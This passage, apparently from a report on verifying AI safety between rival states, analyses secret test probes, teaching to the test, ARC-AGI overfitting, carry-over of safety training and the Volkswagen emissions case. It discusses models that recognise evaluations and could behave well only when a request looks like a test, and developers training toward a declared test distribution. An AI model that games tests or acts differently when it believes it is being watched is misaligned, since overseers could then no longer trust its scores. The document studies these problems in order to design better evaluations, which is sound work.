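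This comparison requires a group that hasn't prepared for the test. For a safety test, that could be a set of models whose developers never trained them for the specification. A small audit is also imprecise. If a pupil answers 40 ordinary questions and five audit questions, each audit question is worth 20 percentage points, and only the average over many pupils is useful. A safety test examines one model, so it would need many audit probes. Audit questions also lose their value once teachers or developers learn to expect them, so two states might agree to reserve a share of the test for them without declaring its contents.

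### When to announce what will be tested

The economist Lazear shows that a public syllabus can make people learn more, so it is not just a concession that the examiner makes for fairness. He published a later version of his model as *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006).

He begins with police officers who want to stop people from speeding. There are Z miles of road and G officers, each of whom can watch one mile. Speeding is worth V to the driver for each mile, and the fine for each mile on which the police catch a driver is K. If drivers don't know where the officers are, the expected fine per mile is

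K × G/Z.

Drivers obey the limit everywhere if this is more than V, and speed everywhere if it is less. If the police announce their locations, drivers slow down on the G patrolled miles, as long as K is more than V, and speed on all the others. Announcing is therefore better when

K × G/Z < V < K.

Lazear states this in symbols, but it can be illustrated with 100 miles of road, 10 officers who each patrol one mile, and a fine of $200. If the officers' locations are secret, the expected fine is $20 per mile. A driver who would pay $10 a mile to speed then obeys the limit on all 100 miles, so the police should keep the locations secret. A driver who would pay $50 a mile obeys on the 10 patrolled miles if the police announce them, and otherwise speeds on all 100. Secrecy would deter this driver only if there were more than 25 officers, because the expected fine would then exceed $50.

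The police can also announce a stretch of road longer than they can cover and hide the officers within it. Lazear gives a real case from the July 4 weekend of 2004, when the California Highway Patrol announced that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80. If the police in the example announce 39 miles and hide the 10 officers there, the expected fine on that stretch is $200 × 10/39, or about $51 per mile. The driver who would pay $50 a mile to speed now obeys the limit on 39 miles instead of 10. A test with a public specification and secretly drawn questions works the same way, because the tested side knows what the test can cover but not which questions the verifier will ask.

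For an exam, items of knowledge replace the miles and questions replace the officers. V is the effort of learning an item, and K is the penalty for being asked about an item one hasn't learned. Lazear gives an example with 100 items and 10 questions, where K is 0.5 and V lies between 0 and 1. If most items are hard to learn, pupils learn on average 0.25 items when the questions are secret and 2.5 when the teacher announces them. If most items are easy, they learn nearly 10 items when the questions are secret and 7.5 when they are announced.

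Lazear thinks this explains some common school practices. Young children find academic work hard, so teachers tell them exactly which ten words will be on Friday's spelling test, while graduate students may hear only the general subject of the exam. He also doesn't think a predictable test is necessarily bad, because pupils who would otherwise learn nothing at least learn what is on it.

### Which kind of learner is an AI developer?

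A well-funded developer seems mostly like a pupil who learns easily. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a verifier could test any of 60 categories of harmful behaviour but has time for only six. Failing a category would cost the developer $500 million in delayed sales, and preparing for one costs $5 million. If the verifier keeps its six categories secret, the expected loss from neglecting a category is $500 million × 6/60, or $50 million, so the developer prepares for all 60. If the verifier announces the six, the developer can ignore the other 54 without risking delayed sales.

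This is a reason to declare a very broad range of behaviour and sample from it in secret. Disclosing only the names of many categories might lead to more safety work than disclosing a few categories in full, though it gives the tested state less protection against unfair questions.

But preparing for a test takes more than computing time if a state must train its model to refuse to do something the state values, such as helping its military with cyberattacks. Suppose the state values that ability at $100 million in each of 60 categories. If the verifier secretly tested six of the 60, the expected penalty would be $50 million per category, and the state would ignore the test. If the verifier announced the six, the state would comply on those six. If it instead declared 25 categories and secretly tested six of them, the expected penalty would rise to $120 million in each, and the state would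 comply on all 25. The parties might therefore need a narrow, heavily tested list for abilities that a state wants to keep, and a broad one for behaviour that nobody wants.

A larger penalty would also make broad testing more effective, but Lazear mentions that higher stakes make people try harder to find out what the examiner will check. Rival states might do this by spying on the verifier.

Lazear's model leaves out two things that matter for testing AI models. First, it assumes that learning one item doesn't make another easier to learn, which Lazear acknowledges is unrealistic, since algebra helps with calculus. Training an AI model to refuse one kind of request may also carry over to others, but experiments are needed to show how far. Second, Lazear concentrates on how a test changes effort, while a verifier also wants to use the score as evidence. Announcing ten of 100 questions may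 be the best way to get a struggling pupil to learn ten things, but a perfect score then doesn't show whether the pupil knows the other 90.

### Where models differ from pupils

A pupil with ten past papers of 50 questions each can practise on 500 questions. A developer with the full generating program can produce millions, or all 300,000 in the toy test with four lists. The pupils in the unnamed district had far less practice than this, yet their mathematics scores were still about seven months ahead of their results on other tests. The same pressure could produce a much wider gap in a model, although more varied practice might also teach it the general rule.

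Developers can also prepare more selectively than schools. A school has to enter the same pupils it teaches everything else, but a developer can copy a model, train the copy for the specification and submit that copy. If the states revise the specification, the developer can start again from the original. When the school district changed its test, scores fell by about half a school year before they recovered, which gave parents some idea of how much the earlier scores had depended on the old test. A developer could retrain in private before the first official test under the revised specification, so the states might never see a similar drop.

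After an exam, pupils only half remember a few of the questions, so a school can often reuse the questions. But a developer's machines can store every question in an AI test, so Truong and colleagues think these tests need stricter secrecy than the SAT.

Models are easier to examine than pupils in one respect. Koretz and colleagues had to worry that pupils were bored or had learned from the previous test. A frozen model doesn't get tired, and a verifier can start every probe in a fresh conversation, so the model has no memory of the last one. The verifier can also give exactly the same model familiar and unfamiliar probes in random order, which makes a gap between its scores on the two much easier to interpret than a gap between scores on two school tests taken weeks apart.

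## Training a model toward the declared distribution

Keeping the probes secret stops a developer from training a model to memorise them, and a fresh draw exposes a model that has only memorised earlier ones. But the developer can still train the model on thousands of similar probes until it does well on any draw from the declared distribution. A good result then doesn't show whether the model would also behave safely when requests look different.

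The score on the secret draw is correct no matter how the developer trained the model, but it covers only the declared distribution. Both states also care about how the model behaves outside that distribution.

### How much practice a program allows

In the toy test with four lists, a developer with the generating program can print all 300,000 probes, write a safe response to each, and train the model on all of them. If a probe and its response take about 500 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), the total is 150 million tokens. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained each of several fairly small language models on 550 billion tokens, so the whole declared distribution would add less than 0.03 percent to the training data of such a model. Even if the verifier then drew its 1,000 probes in secret, the model would already have trained on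 all of them.

A larger program can generate too many probes to print, but the scores on practice and secret probes still converge. A developer who draws a new probe from the program and records the model's response before training on it is running the same test as the verifier. Both probes come from the same distribution, so on average the model fails them equally often. With a fixed practice set, the developer eventually has to reuse probes, and the model can improve on those by memorising them.

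A simple case shows how the amount of practice material matters. Suppose a developer has m finished models and picks the one with the lowest failure rate on N practice probes that none of them has trained on. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model's practice rate is within

√(ln(2m/δ) / (2N))

of its true rate on the declared distribution. With 1,000 models, a δ of 5 percent and 12,000 practice probes, which is the size of AILuminate's practice set, that is 2.1 percentage points. With a million probes from a published program, it is about 0.2 points. Training adjusts a model far more finely than picking one of 1,000, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly, but there too the gap usually shrinks as the practice material grows.

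Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues measured this for game-playing AI in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their Procgen benchmark consists of 16 simple video games in which a program creates every level. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on levels they hadn't seen. In almost every game, agents with a small training set did much better on the levels they had practised than on new ones. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. Every agent trained for the same 200 million steps, so those with more levels had more variety but no extra practice time.

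In another experiment, the agents always met the levels in the same order and started again from the first level whenever they failed. They rarely got past the twentieth. They became competent at the early levels, but when Cobbe and colleagues put the levels in random order, the agents' performance showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. A test has roughly the same problem when all its questions are public.

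These were small networks learning from scratch, so 10,000 game levels is a poor estimate of how many harmful requests a modern language model would need to train on. Such a model already knows a great deal and may need far fewer. Cobbe and colleagues also generated their test levels with the same program as the training levels, so an agent that closed the gap had learned the game but might still have failed if the rules changed.

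### What happened to ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles meant to be impossible to prepare for. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids and has its own hidden rule, which turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first version in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released a harder one in 2025. The Foundation publishes some puzzles as examples and keeps others hidden for official scoring, so ARC-AGI resembles a test between states with a practice set and a secret draw.

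The Foundation now thinks that hiding the puzzles was not enough. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say that AI models have become overfitted to both versions. They think this happened because the hidden puzzles were too similar to the public ones and models had trained on a lot of public material, and they don't claim that anyone leaked the hidden puzzles.

A later paper from the Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how a developer could exploit this. The developer asks a model to invent and solve puzzles of the same kind, checks the solutions by machine, trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats. After millions of invented puzzles, almost any hidden puzzle would be close to one the model had practised. The Foundation believes that something like this happened, on purpose or as a side effect of other training.

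The Foundation's published evidence is a short passage from the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model. The model receives the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the Foundation's prompt mentions neither ARC-AGI nor any colours. The model nevertheless called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours those numbers stand for in ARC-AGI. A model picking two different colours at random from the ten would match both about once in 90 tries.

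The passage is good evidence that Gemini 3 had trained on ARC-AGI material, but weak evidence for the rest of the claim. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, so a model could have learned the colours from ordinary web pages without anyone generating new puzzles. The passage also doesn't show how much the training helped, and Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure the effect or tell whether it was accidental. The Foundation was also working on a replacement for the two benchmarks, which may have made it more inclined to see them as no longer useful.

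The mechanism is still plausible, and developers could have used it without a published generating program. The Foundation advises making hidden questions different in kind from the public examples. States can't simply adopt this advice, because the tested side would object that it had agreed to one test and been given another.

### Training on one program's puzzles

In November 2026, Nguyen and Trinh tested whether a model that learns a generating program's output also gets better at anything else (*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*). They used ARC-AGI-2, the harder version of the puzzles, and started from a small model with 4 billion parameters, built by the NVARC team at the chip company NVIDIA.

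In one experiment, researchers wrote 72 short programs, each producing puzzles with its own rule. They trained the model on 36,000 of these puzzles and 1,090 real ones. Training took about 48 hours on one graphics card. They then tested the model on new puzzles from the same 72 programs and on 30 real puzzles, which together had 47 grids to solve.

| | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
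| New puzzles from the 72 programs | 14 of 240 (5.8%) | 148 of 240 (61.7%) |
| Grids from real puzzles | 9 of 47 (19%) | 8 of 47 (17%) |

The model became about ten times as good at the generated puzzles and no better at the real ones. Forty-seven grids is a small sample, so a modest gain could have gone unnoticed. But Nguyen and Trinh also submitted two saved versions of the trained model to the Foundation's test on 120 hidden puzzles, and these versions scored 27.2 and 26.5. The original model had averaged 29.0 over four runs. Scores from identical setups typically vary by about two points, so the training may not have made the model worse, but there is no sign that it made the model better.

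A bigger generator did no better. Nguyen and Trinh built one with 12,000 rules and checked that each rule behaved differently from the others on a fixed set of inputs. After they rejected puzzles that any of 12 simple shortcuts could solve, 95,993 remained. A model trained on all of these plus 1,920 records of real puzzles scored 28.6, while the same starting model trained only on the real records averaged 31.7 over 22 runs. On their own, the six checkpoints (saved versions of a model) that had trained on synthetic puzzles scored between 26.5 and 29.3. Nguyen and Trinh ran each of the six only once, but all six scored below the 31.7 average.

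One likely reason is that the generated puzzles didn't look much like real ones. The solution had the same shape as the starting grid in 10 percent of the large generator's puzzles, compared with 70 percent of the real evaluation puzzles. Every generated puzzle also had a colour key along its border, always with the same six entries. A model could learn to read that key once and rely on it, but new symbols keep appearing in real puzzles. The count of 12,000 distinct rules showed that the rules differed from each other, but not that they covered what real puzzles require. Two states could make the same mistake if they judged their program's coverage by how many different probes it can produce.

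Generated practice may still help in some cases. NVARC won the Foundation's 2025 competition with a score of 24 percent, against 16.5 for the runner-up, and about 90 percent of the 104,539 puzzles used to train its model were synthetic. A language model wrote the synthetic puzzles, which may have made them more varied than puzzles generated by a fixed set of rules. The win doesn't prove that these puzzles were responsible, because the team also trained its model further on the examples in each test puzzle. Nguyen and Trinh started from NVARC's model, which had already been trained on many synthetic puzzles, so training it on more may have added little.

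### Whether to publish the program

Nguyen and Trinh's experiment is an argument against giving the developer the full generating program. A developer that has the program can produce a gain like their jump from 5.8 to 61.7 percent on the same probes that determine the score. If the developer receives only the categories, the writing instructions and a practice set, it has to build its own generator. Nguyen and Trinh were in that position, and their success on their own puzzles didn't carry over to someone else's. If the developer's training lowers the failure rate on the secret probes, the model has at least learned something that works outside the developer's own generator.

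The argument is modest because it rests on a small model solving puzzles, while safety tests measure behaviour. Large developers might still cover the space, as the Foundation believes they did using only its public examples.

The hidden puzzles belong to the same collection as the real puzzles in the training data. The gain from real puzzles, from 29.0 to 31.7, therefore shows only that practising on examples helps a model with a secret draw from the same distribution, not that it makes the model better at anything else.

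If the tested state still insists on seeing the full program, the parties could have several teams write programs independently and draw some probes from each. A developer could still train on all of the programs, but it would gain less by exploiting the quirks of any one.

### Practice in the format of a test

Practice helps a model partly by making it familiar with the kind of task in the test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use the phrase "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training. For example, a developer that knows a test is multiple-choice might include more multiple-choice questions in its training data. They don't consider this malpractice, and they distinguish it from training on the test data itself.

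This makes it hard to compare models, because one may have been trained more on the task than another. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore give every model the same training on the task before testing it. When they did this for "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size, most of the sudden jumps vanished.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Benchmarks meant to test similar skills often rank the same models differently. When all models first received the same training for each benchmark, rankings that had disagreed strongly agreed almost perfectly, even within a single family of models.

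Familiarity with a test's tasks can raise a model's score a lot. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compared a model trained on mathematics with versions of it that other researchers had trained further to reason better. In published results, the further-trained versions scored about 27 percentage points higher on average. Wang and Heckel then briefly trained all the models on the test's own tasks. Each model first practised on one problem with a known answer, then answered the benchmark's problems repeatedly and trained toward its most frequent answer to each, without seeing the correct answers. The gap then almost disappeared. One exception, a model that had learned from the output of a much stronger model, kept its lead.

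Wang and Heckel also checked whether their models were memorising. They trained each model on half of a set of mathematics problems and tested it on both halves. The scores were almost the same. A verifier that drew secret problems from the half left out of training would have found nothing suspicious, because the models had learned the type of problem and not the individual items.

Training every model alike is less useful for most of the six-category test. The verifier wants to know how the frozen model will treat real users, and training it on the test would change that behaviour. Zhang and colleagues accept that direct testing is still the way to judge a model as people will use it. The states would also have to agree on the training data. When Wang and Heckel trained one model on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets, its accuracy on the same test varied by more than 16 points.

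The method makes more sense for a test of dangerous capabilities, where the verifier asks what a model could do in the wrong hands. Wang and Heckel found that models that did poorly on a set of clinical cases reached roughly the accuracy of doctors after practising the task. A test of dangerous capabilities also reverses the tested state's incentive, because a low score looks safer. Fine-tuning can hide an ability without removing it, according to a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, so a low score may not mean that the model lacks the ability.

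Practice in the format can't always make up for missing knowledge, though. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents on topics related to biological weapons from a model's training data, then tested the model with multiple-choice questions on relatively harmless biology that stands in for the dangerous kind. To find out whether the filtered model did badly because it lacked the knowledge or because it wasn't used to such questions, they trained it and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 documents of multiple-choice practice on other subjects.

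| | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 43.6% | 45.6% |
| Filtered model | 33.9% | 35.8% |

Both models improved by about 2 points, and the gap between them stayed close to 10. The paper concludes that the filtered model is most likely ignorant of the subject. This result conflicts less with the other findings than it might seem, because both models had already seen millions of instruction-following examples, including multiple-choice questions, so further training may have added little familiarity with the format.

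O'Brien and colleagues first had to remove questions that models could answer from the choices alone. They showed three other models only the four possible answers to each question, and each model picked the right one at least half the time, when guessing would give 25 percent. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly this way, nearly a third of the set. A safety test could have similar shortcuts. If every harmful request in the declared distribution came with an unusually elaborate excuse, a model could pass by refusing any request that came with one.

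### How far safety training carries over

Training a model to refuse requests about attacking power grids may also make it safer in areas outside the declared distribution. If this effect is large, training toward that distribution is less of a worry.

O'Brien and colleagues tested part of this on two small models. One had trained on ordinary text and the other on text with toxic and harmful material filtered out. They gave the models several kinds of extra safety training, using a dataset of harmful requests. They then used five methods of attack to try to make the models comply with 250 other requests from the same dataset.

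- Filtering made the model only slightly harder to corrupt by further training. It made the model much more vulnerable, on average, to prompts that included examples of harmful answers.
- Circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful requests disrupt its internal processing, worked well.
- Training the models to give plausible but wrong answers to harmful requests was largely ineffective.

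The success of circuit breaking shows that safety training can carry over to new requests and several forms of attack. The filtering result shows that narrow tests can mislead. The filtered model would have ranked as slightly safer if the specification had included only attacks by further training, and as less safe if it had included only prompts with harmful examples. These models had only 1.7 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues caution against assuming that the results apply to the largest models.

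Their larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, had a similar weakness. Those trained without the dangerous biology could still use it when someone put it in the prompt. A test made up only of direct questions would miss this and overstate such a model's safety. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined documents in the prompt with further training.

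Ordinary safety training may not go very deep. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo existing protections against tampering with a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer. Their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps. These numbers measure how well a protection resists removal, not how widely it applies. But if training changes a model's behaviour only superficially, it is more plausible that the change covers little more than the examples the developer used.

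None of these experiments trained a model against one family of harmful behaviour and tested it on another. The two states would need to know, for instance, whether training a model to refuse weapons requests also makes it less likely to conceal its actions from its supervisors. These behaviours have little in common on the surface, since refusing requests concerns what the model tells a stranger and concealment concerns how it behaves while doing a job.

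The states could measure this on the six-category test before they settle its design. They would take a model, train it against five of the categories, test it on the sixth, and then repeat the process with a different category left out each time. The carry-over for the category left out is

c = (fall in its failure rate) / (average fall in the other five).

If a model at first fails 10 percent of the probes in every category, and training brings the five down to 1 percent and the sixth to 7 percent, then c is 3/9, or one third. If c is near 1, the states could test a few categories and learn something about the rest, but if it is near 0, the results for each category are evidence only about that category, and a harmful behaviour that nobody listed would be as common as before training. The states could measure c on models that anyone can download, although the results might not hold for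 their own models.

### When training toward the test is what the agreement wants

A developer accused of training toward the test can reasonably reply that the states wrote the specification to stop models from doing certain things, and that it has made its model stop doing them. Learner drivers practise parking because the driving test includes it, and nobody calls that cheating. Cobbe and colleagues similarly used generated levels so that agents could succeed only by learning the game.

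How good the reply is depends on how much of the real danger the declared distribution covers. Let w be the share of real harmful requests that resemble the declared ones. The overall failure rate on real harmful requests is then

w × (failure rate on declared kinds) + (1 − w) × (failure rate on other kinds).

The model in the last example failed 10 percent of everything before training and now fails 1 percent of the declared kinds and 7 percent of the others. Its overall failure rate has fallen from 10 percent to 2.2 percent if w is 0.8, but only to 5.8 percent if w is 0.2. The test measures a 1 percent failure rate in both cases. Training has made the model safer either way, so the agreement has achieved something, but when w is 0.2 the score greatly overstates the improvement.

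The share w can also change. Most people who misuse a model probably try a few obvious requests and give up, and training on the declared distribution may stop them. A determined attacker keeps trying until something works, and ends up using kinds of request the developer never trained on. The failure rate that applies to this attacker is 7 percent. A public specification helps this attacker, because it shows which requests the developer had most reason to fix.

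The reply therefore holds best for common, well-understood misuse, where the states can collect real examples and build a distribution that resembles them. It is weaker for rare attacks by capable people, and weakest for behaviour nobody has seen yet. It also assumes that the developer releases the same model it trained for the test.

### Measuring closeness with three scores

The verifier can estimate how closely a developer has trained toward the declared distribution by giving the same frozen model three sets of probes: the published practice set, the secret draw, and off-specification probes, which the agreed procedure wouldn't produce. An off-specification probe might supply a dangerous document instead of asking for its contents.

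The off-specification probes may be harder than the practice and secret probes, so the verifier also runs all three sets on reference models whose developers never prepared for this test. In the invented results below, the reference models fail 8 percent of the practice and secret probes and 10 percent of the off-specification ones.

| Model | Practice | Secret | Off-specification | Likely explanation |
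|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference models | 8% | 8% | 10% | No preparation |
| Model A | 0% | 8% | 10% | Memorised the practice set |
| Model B | 1% | 1% | 4% | Learned the declared distribution, with some carry-over |
| Model C | 1% | 1% | 1.25% | Equally safer on all three sets |

The gap between the practice and secret scores measures memorisation, but it is useful only if the developer has a limited practice set. If the developer has the full program, the two scores converge, and only the off-specification score can provide more information.

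For the other gap, the verifier can compare ratios. Let S and O be the tested model's failure rates on the secret and off-specification probes, and S₀ and O₀ the same rates for the reference models. The measure of closeness is

K = (O/S) / (O₀/S₀).

A K of about 1 means that the model improved as much outside the declared distribution as inside it. Model C has a K of 1. Model B has a K of 4 divided by 1.25, or 3.2, so it fails off-specification probes about three times as often as its secret score would suggest. Subtracting the rates instead would be misleading when failures are rare. Model C avoids seven-eighths of the reference models' failures on both sets, but the gap between its failure rates has shrunk from 2 points to 0.25, which would wrongly suggest that it is especially good at unfamiliar questions.

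Estimating K takes a fair number of off-specification probes. If Model B fails 12 of 1,200 secret probes and 12 of 300 off-specification ones, the difference is unlikely to be chance. The upper bound on its failure rate on the declared distribution is 1.6 percent, and even at that rate, a model with a K of 1 would fail 12 or more of the 300 only about 2 percent of the time. With 50 off-specification probes, the same 4 percent rate would mean two failures, which could easily be bad luck. If the model fails no secret probes, S is zero and K is undefined. The verifier can then use the upper bound on S, which gives a cautious, low estimate of K.

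Both states can conclude from a high K that the score on the secret draw overstates how safe the model is elsewhere, but not that the developer did anything wrong. A low K is reassuring only about the kinds of off-specification probe the verifier included.

The verifier could also try to inflate K by choosing probes it knows the rival's model fails. The reference models correct for probes that are hard for all models, but not for probes aimed at one model. The tested state would therefore want some say in how the verifier chooses probes, even though it can't see them in advance.

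## Failures outside the declared distribution, and tests held in reserve

If the procedure for generating test questions never attaches a document to a request, even a million secret questions drawn from it will contain no attached documents, and the score will not measure how the model handles them.

### How far the two failure rates can differ

Let P be the declared distribution and Q the distribution of harmful requests in ordinary use. As with the generated data that Couteau and colleagues analyse, the mismatch between them is the total variation distance τ, with the maximum taken over all sets of requests A:

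τ = max |Q(A) − P(A)| = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|.

The set with the largest difference contains every request that is more common in use than in the test. The sum is halved because both distributions add up to 1, so Q's total excess on some requests equals its total shortfall on others, and the sum counts both.

The rule that the two failure rates differ by at most τ has a short proof. Let f(x) be the probability that the model fails on request x. Its failure rate is Σ P(x)f(x) in the test and Σ Q(x)f(x) in use, so

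rate in use − rate in test = Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) f(x) ≤ τ.

Dropping the terms where Q(x) is smaller than P(x) can only raise the sum. In the remaining terms, f(x) is at most 1, so they add up to at most τ. Swapping P and Q gives the same limit in the other direction. A model that fails on exactly the requests that are more common in use than in the test reaches the limit, so nobody can tighten it without knowing more about the model.

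Here is an invented case with three kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Share of the test | Share of real harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 60% | 50% |
| Question disguised as fiction | 40% | 20% |
| Question about an attached document | 0% | 30% |

The distance is 30 percentage points. A model that is safe on the first two kinds and always fails on the third gets a perfect score but fails 30 percent of the time in use. If a model passes all 1,200 probes, the verifier can conclude that its failure rate in use is at most 0.25 + 30, or 30.25 percent. Passing 1.2 million probes would lower that limit only to 30.00025 percent.

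Most models would do much better than this worst case. A model that fails on 5 percent of the document questions and on no others has a failure rate of 1.5 percent in use.

The table also makes the test look stronger than it is, because it assumes that the model treats all requests of one kind alike. In the toy test with four lists, hardly any real request would match one of the 300,000 probes word for word. If we compare exact texts, the distance between the probes and the real requests is therefore close to 1, and the bound allows any failure rate. Comparing kinds of request instead is valid only if the model's failures depend on the kind and not on small details of wording, and the verifier needs separate evidence for that.

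### Telling a test from ordinary use

The same number measures how easily anyone could tell the test from real use. Suppose someone must guess the source of a single request that is equally likely to come from either. The best strategy is to guess "use" whenever the request is more common in use than in the test, and this is right with probability ½(1 + τ), or 65 percent in the example. A model that behaved well only when a request looked like a test could come close to the worst case above.

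A precise public specification makes this easier. A program produces prompts with regular lengths, formats and phrasing, while real users make typos, paste in half an email and change the subject. Anyone with the program can generate as many examples as they want and compare them with ordinary conversations. It could also happen by accident. If a developer does most of its safety training on prompts in the agreed style, the model may learn to be careful with that style in particular. Keeping the selected questions secret doesn't help, since every selection has the same style.

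There is good evidence that models can recognise tests, at least when someone asks them to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and from real use. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test item as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. This doesn't establish that models consider whether they are being tested when no one asks, or that they behave differently if they think they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large panel of experts, concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment.

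### Car emissions

Regulators of diesel cars have already faced a similar problem. Until 2017, European cars had to pass a laboratory test in which the car stood on rollers and followed a fixed pattern of speeds for just under 20 minutes. The speed at each second was public, and the American laboratory cycles were public too.

Volkswagen's software detected whether the car was on a test bench. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, it used signals such as steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

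More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed this. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported the results of driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. The two Volkswagens exceeded the American limit by a factor of 5 to 35, while the third car, a BMW, mostly complied. Buchsbaum and colleagues point out that government agencies had access to the cars all along and would have found the excess if they had changed their method.

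The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, JRC, blames weak enforcement as well as weak test procedures, and notes that the Commission had started preparing road tests before the scandal broke. From 2017, new car models also had to pass a Real-Driving Emissions test, or RDE, on public roads. The regulation, (EU) 2017/1151 with its amendments of 2018, sets out the permitted conditions:

- The trip lasts 90 to 120 minutes and includes at least 16 km each of urban, rural and motorway driving, with 29 to 44 percent of the distance in the urban part.
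- The air temperature is between −7 and 35°C, and the altitude is at most 1,300 metres.
- There are limits on how much the route climbs and on how sharply the driver accelerates.
- Below 0°C, above 30°C or above 700 metres, the conditions count as "extended", and the tester divides the measured emissions by 1.6 before comparing them with the limit.

This is close to a test with a public design and varying questions. Carmakers know the conditions, but they can't tune an engine to one pattern of speeds, because traffic, weather and route differ on every trip. The resemblance isn't perfect, because nobody draws the trips at random.

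RDE also has a declared distribution with limits. *On-road emissions of passenger cars beyond Real-Driving Emissions test* (Suarez-Bertoa, Valverde and colleagues) explains that the procedure covers "normal driving" and that less frequent situations outside its boundaries invalidate the test. If a tester accelerates too hard, the result is therefore void, even if the car's emissions were high.

The same team then drove 19 diesel, petrol and natural gas cars, including some of the best-selling models in the EU, on baseline trips and on trips outside the permitted conditions. The JRC's *On road vehicle emissions beyond RDE conditions* (2019) describes this campaign, which took place in 2017 and 2018. The published version, *On-road emissions of passenger cars beyond the boundary conditions* (Suarez-Bertoa, Valverde and colleagues, 2019), reports that carbon monoxide emissions were up to 7.5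 times higher in the more dynamic tests. The highest particle count came from a petrol car with port fuel injection, also during dynamic driving.

The RDE rules set no limit for carbon monoxide, and the particle limit didn't apply to that type of petrol engine. The worst results were therefore for pollutants the rules didn't restrict, in driving that didn't count as a valid test. A regulator that looked only at valid RDE results would have missed them. These results don't prove that anyone designed cars to run clean only under the conditions the rules covered, since hard acceleration tends to make petrol engines run dirtier anyway, and Suarez-Bertoa and colleagues call their sample limited.

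The newer diesels in the study met the on-road limit for nitrogen oxides in the regular RDE tests. The road test seems to have reduced the emissions it measured, as one would hope from a better declared distribution.

Some testers now deliberately look outside the boundaries. TNO (2019), a Dutch research institute, listed special situations in which emissions might be high, grouped by road and weather, type of trip, driving style and vehicle condition. It wrote the list for approval authorities and other third parties, who could use it to monitor the riskiest cases first.

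### Broader tests and more realistic probes

The obvious remedy is to declare more kinds of questions. If the states in the invented case make questions about attached documents 30 percent of the test and adjust the other two shares to match real use, the distance between kinds falls to zero.

Adding categories to the declared distribution requires more probes to keep the same precision in each one. If the six-category test grew to 60 categories but the total stayed at 1,200 probes, each category would get 20, and a clean result would support an upper bound of only 13.9 percent on the failure rate in any one category. To keep 200 probes per category, the verifier would need 12,000. The negotiators would also have ten times as many definitions to argue about, and they still couldn't include a kind of request that nobody had thought of.

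Alternatively, the states could model some of the probes on real use. If a fraction λ of the test comes from real harmful requests and the rest from the old procedure, the new distribution is (1 − λ)P + λQ. Its distance from Q is (1 − λ)τ, so taking half the probes from real records would halve it, from 30 points to 15 in the example.

Real records are hard to get, though. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, finding 600 harmful ones means searching about 600,000. The company under test holds most of those conversations and has an incentive to hand over a flattering selection. Its users may also never have agreed to let a foreign government read them. A new model has no users yet, so the records would have to come from an older one. They would show how people misused the older model, but capable attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working.

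### Secret weights on public categories

Another idea is to publish the categories but hide how much each one counts, as the employer hides the pay weights in the model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer.

Suppose a model fails 10 percent of the probes in both weapons and fraud. By spending its whole safety budget on one category, the developer could cut the weapons rate to zero or the fraud rate to 2 percent. Splitting the budget would leave rates of 5 percent for weapons and 6 percent for fraud. If the test publicly gives each category half the weight, spending everything on weapons gives an overall rate of 5 percent, slightly better than the 5.5 percent from splitting.

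Now suppose the pass mark is 6 percent, and a coin toss after the freeze decides whether the weights are 80 and 20 or 20 and 80. A developer that spent its whole budget on weapons gets 2 percent or 8 percent and fails half the time. One that split the budget gets 5.2 or 5.8 percent and always passes.

Truong and colleagues discuss a related result by Braverman and Garg (2020), who study people who spend money or effort changing their features to satisfy a classifier. They find that the classifier must be somewhat random to achieve the most accuracy after subtracting what people spend. A test with a hidden, changing set of questions already has such randomness, because the same model can score differently on two draws of questions. Braverman and Garg are sceptical of relying on secrecy itself, since "some information is bound to leak over time".

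For rival states, secret weights don't seem worth the trouble. The joint seed would have to choose them, because otherwise the verifier could pick whichever set hurt the rival most. A borderline model could then pass or fail by chance, which is hard to defend in public. The states could get the same result openly by requiring a rate of at most 6 percent in each category, because the developer that neglected fraud would then fail for certain. More importantly, weights only change how much each declared category counts, so a question about an attached document would remain outside the test.

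### A reserved share

The remaining option is to leave part of the test undeclared. The parties would agree on the size of this part and on which behaviours count as failures, but the verifier alone would decide what the probes look like.

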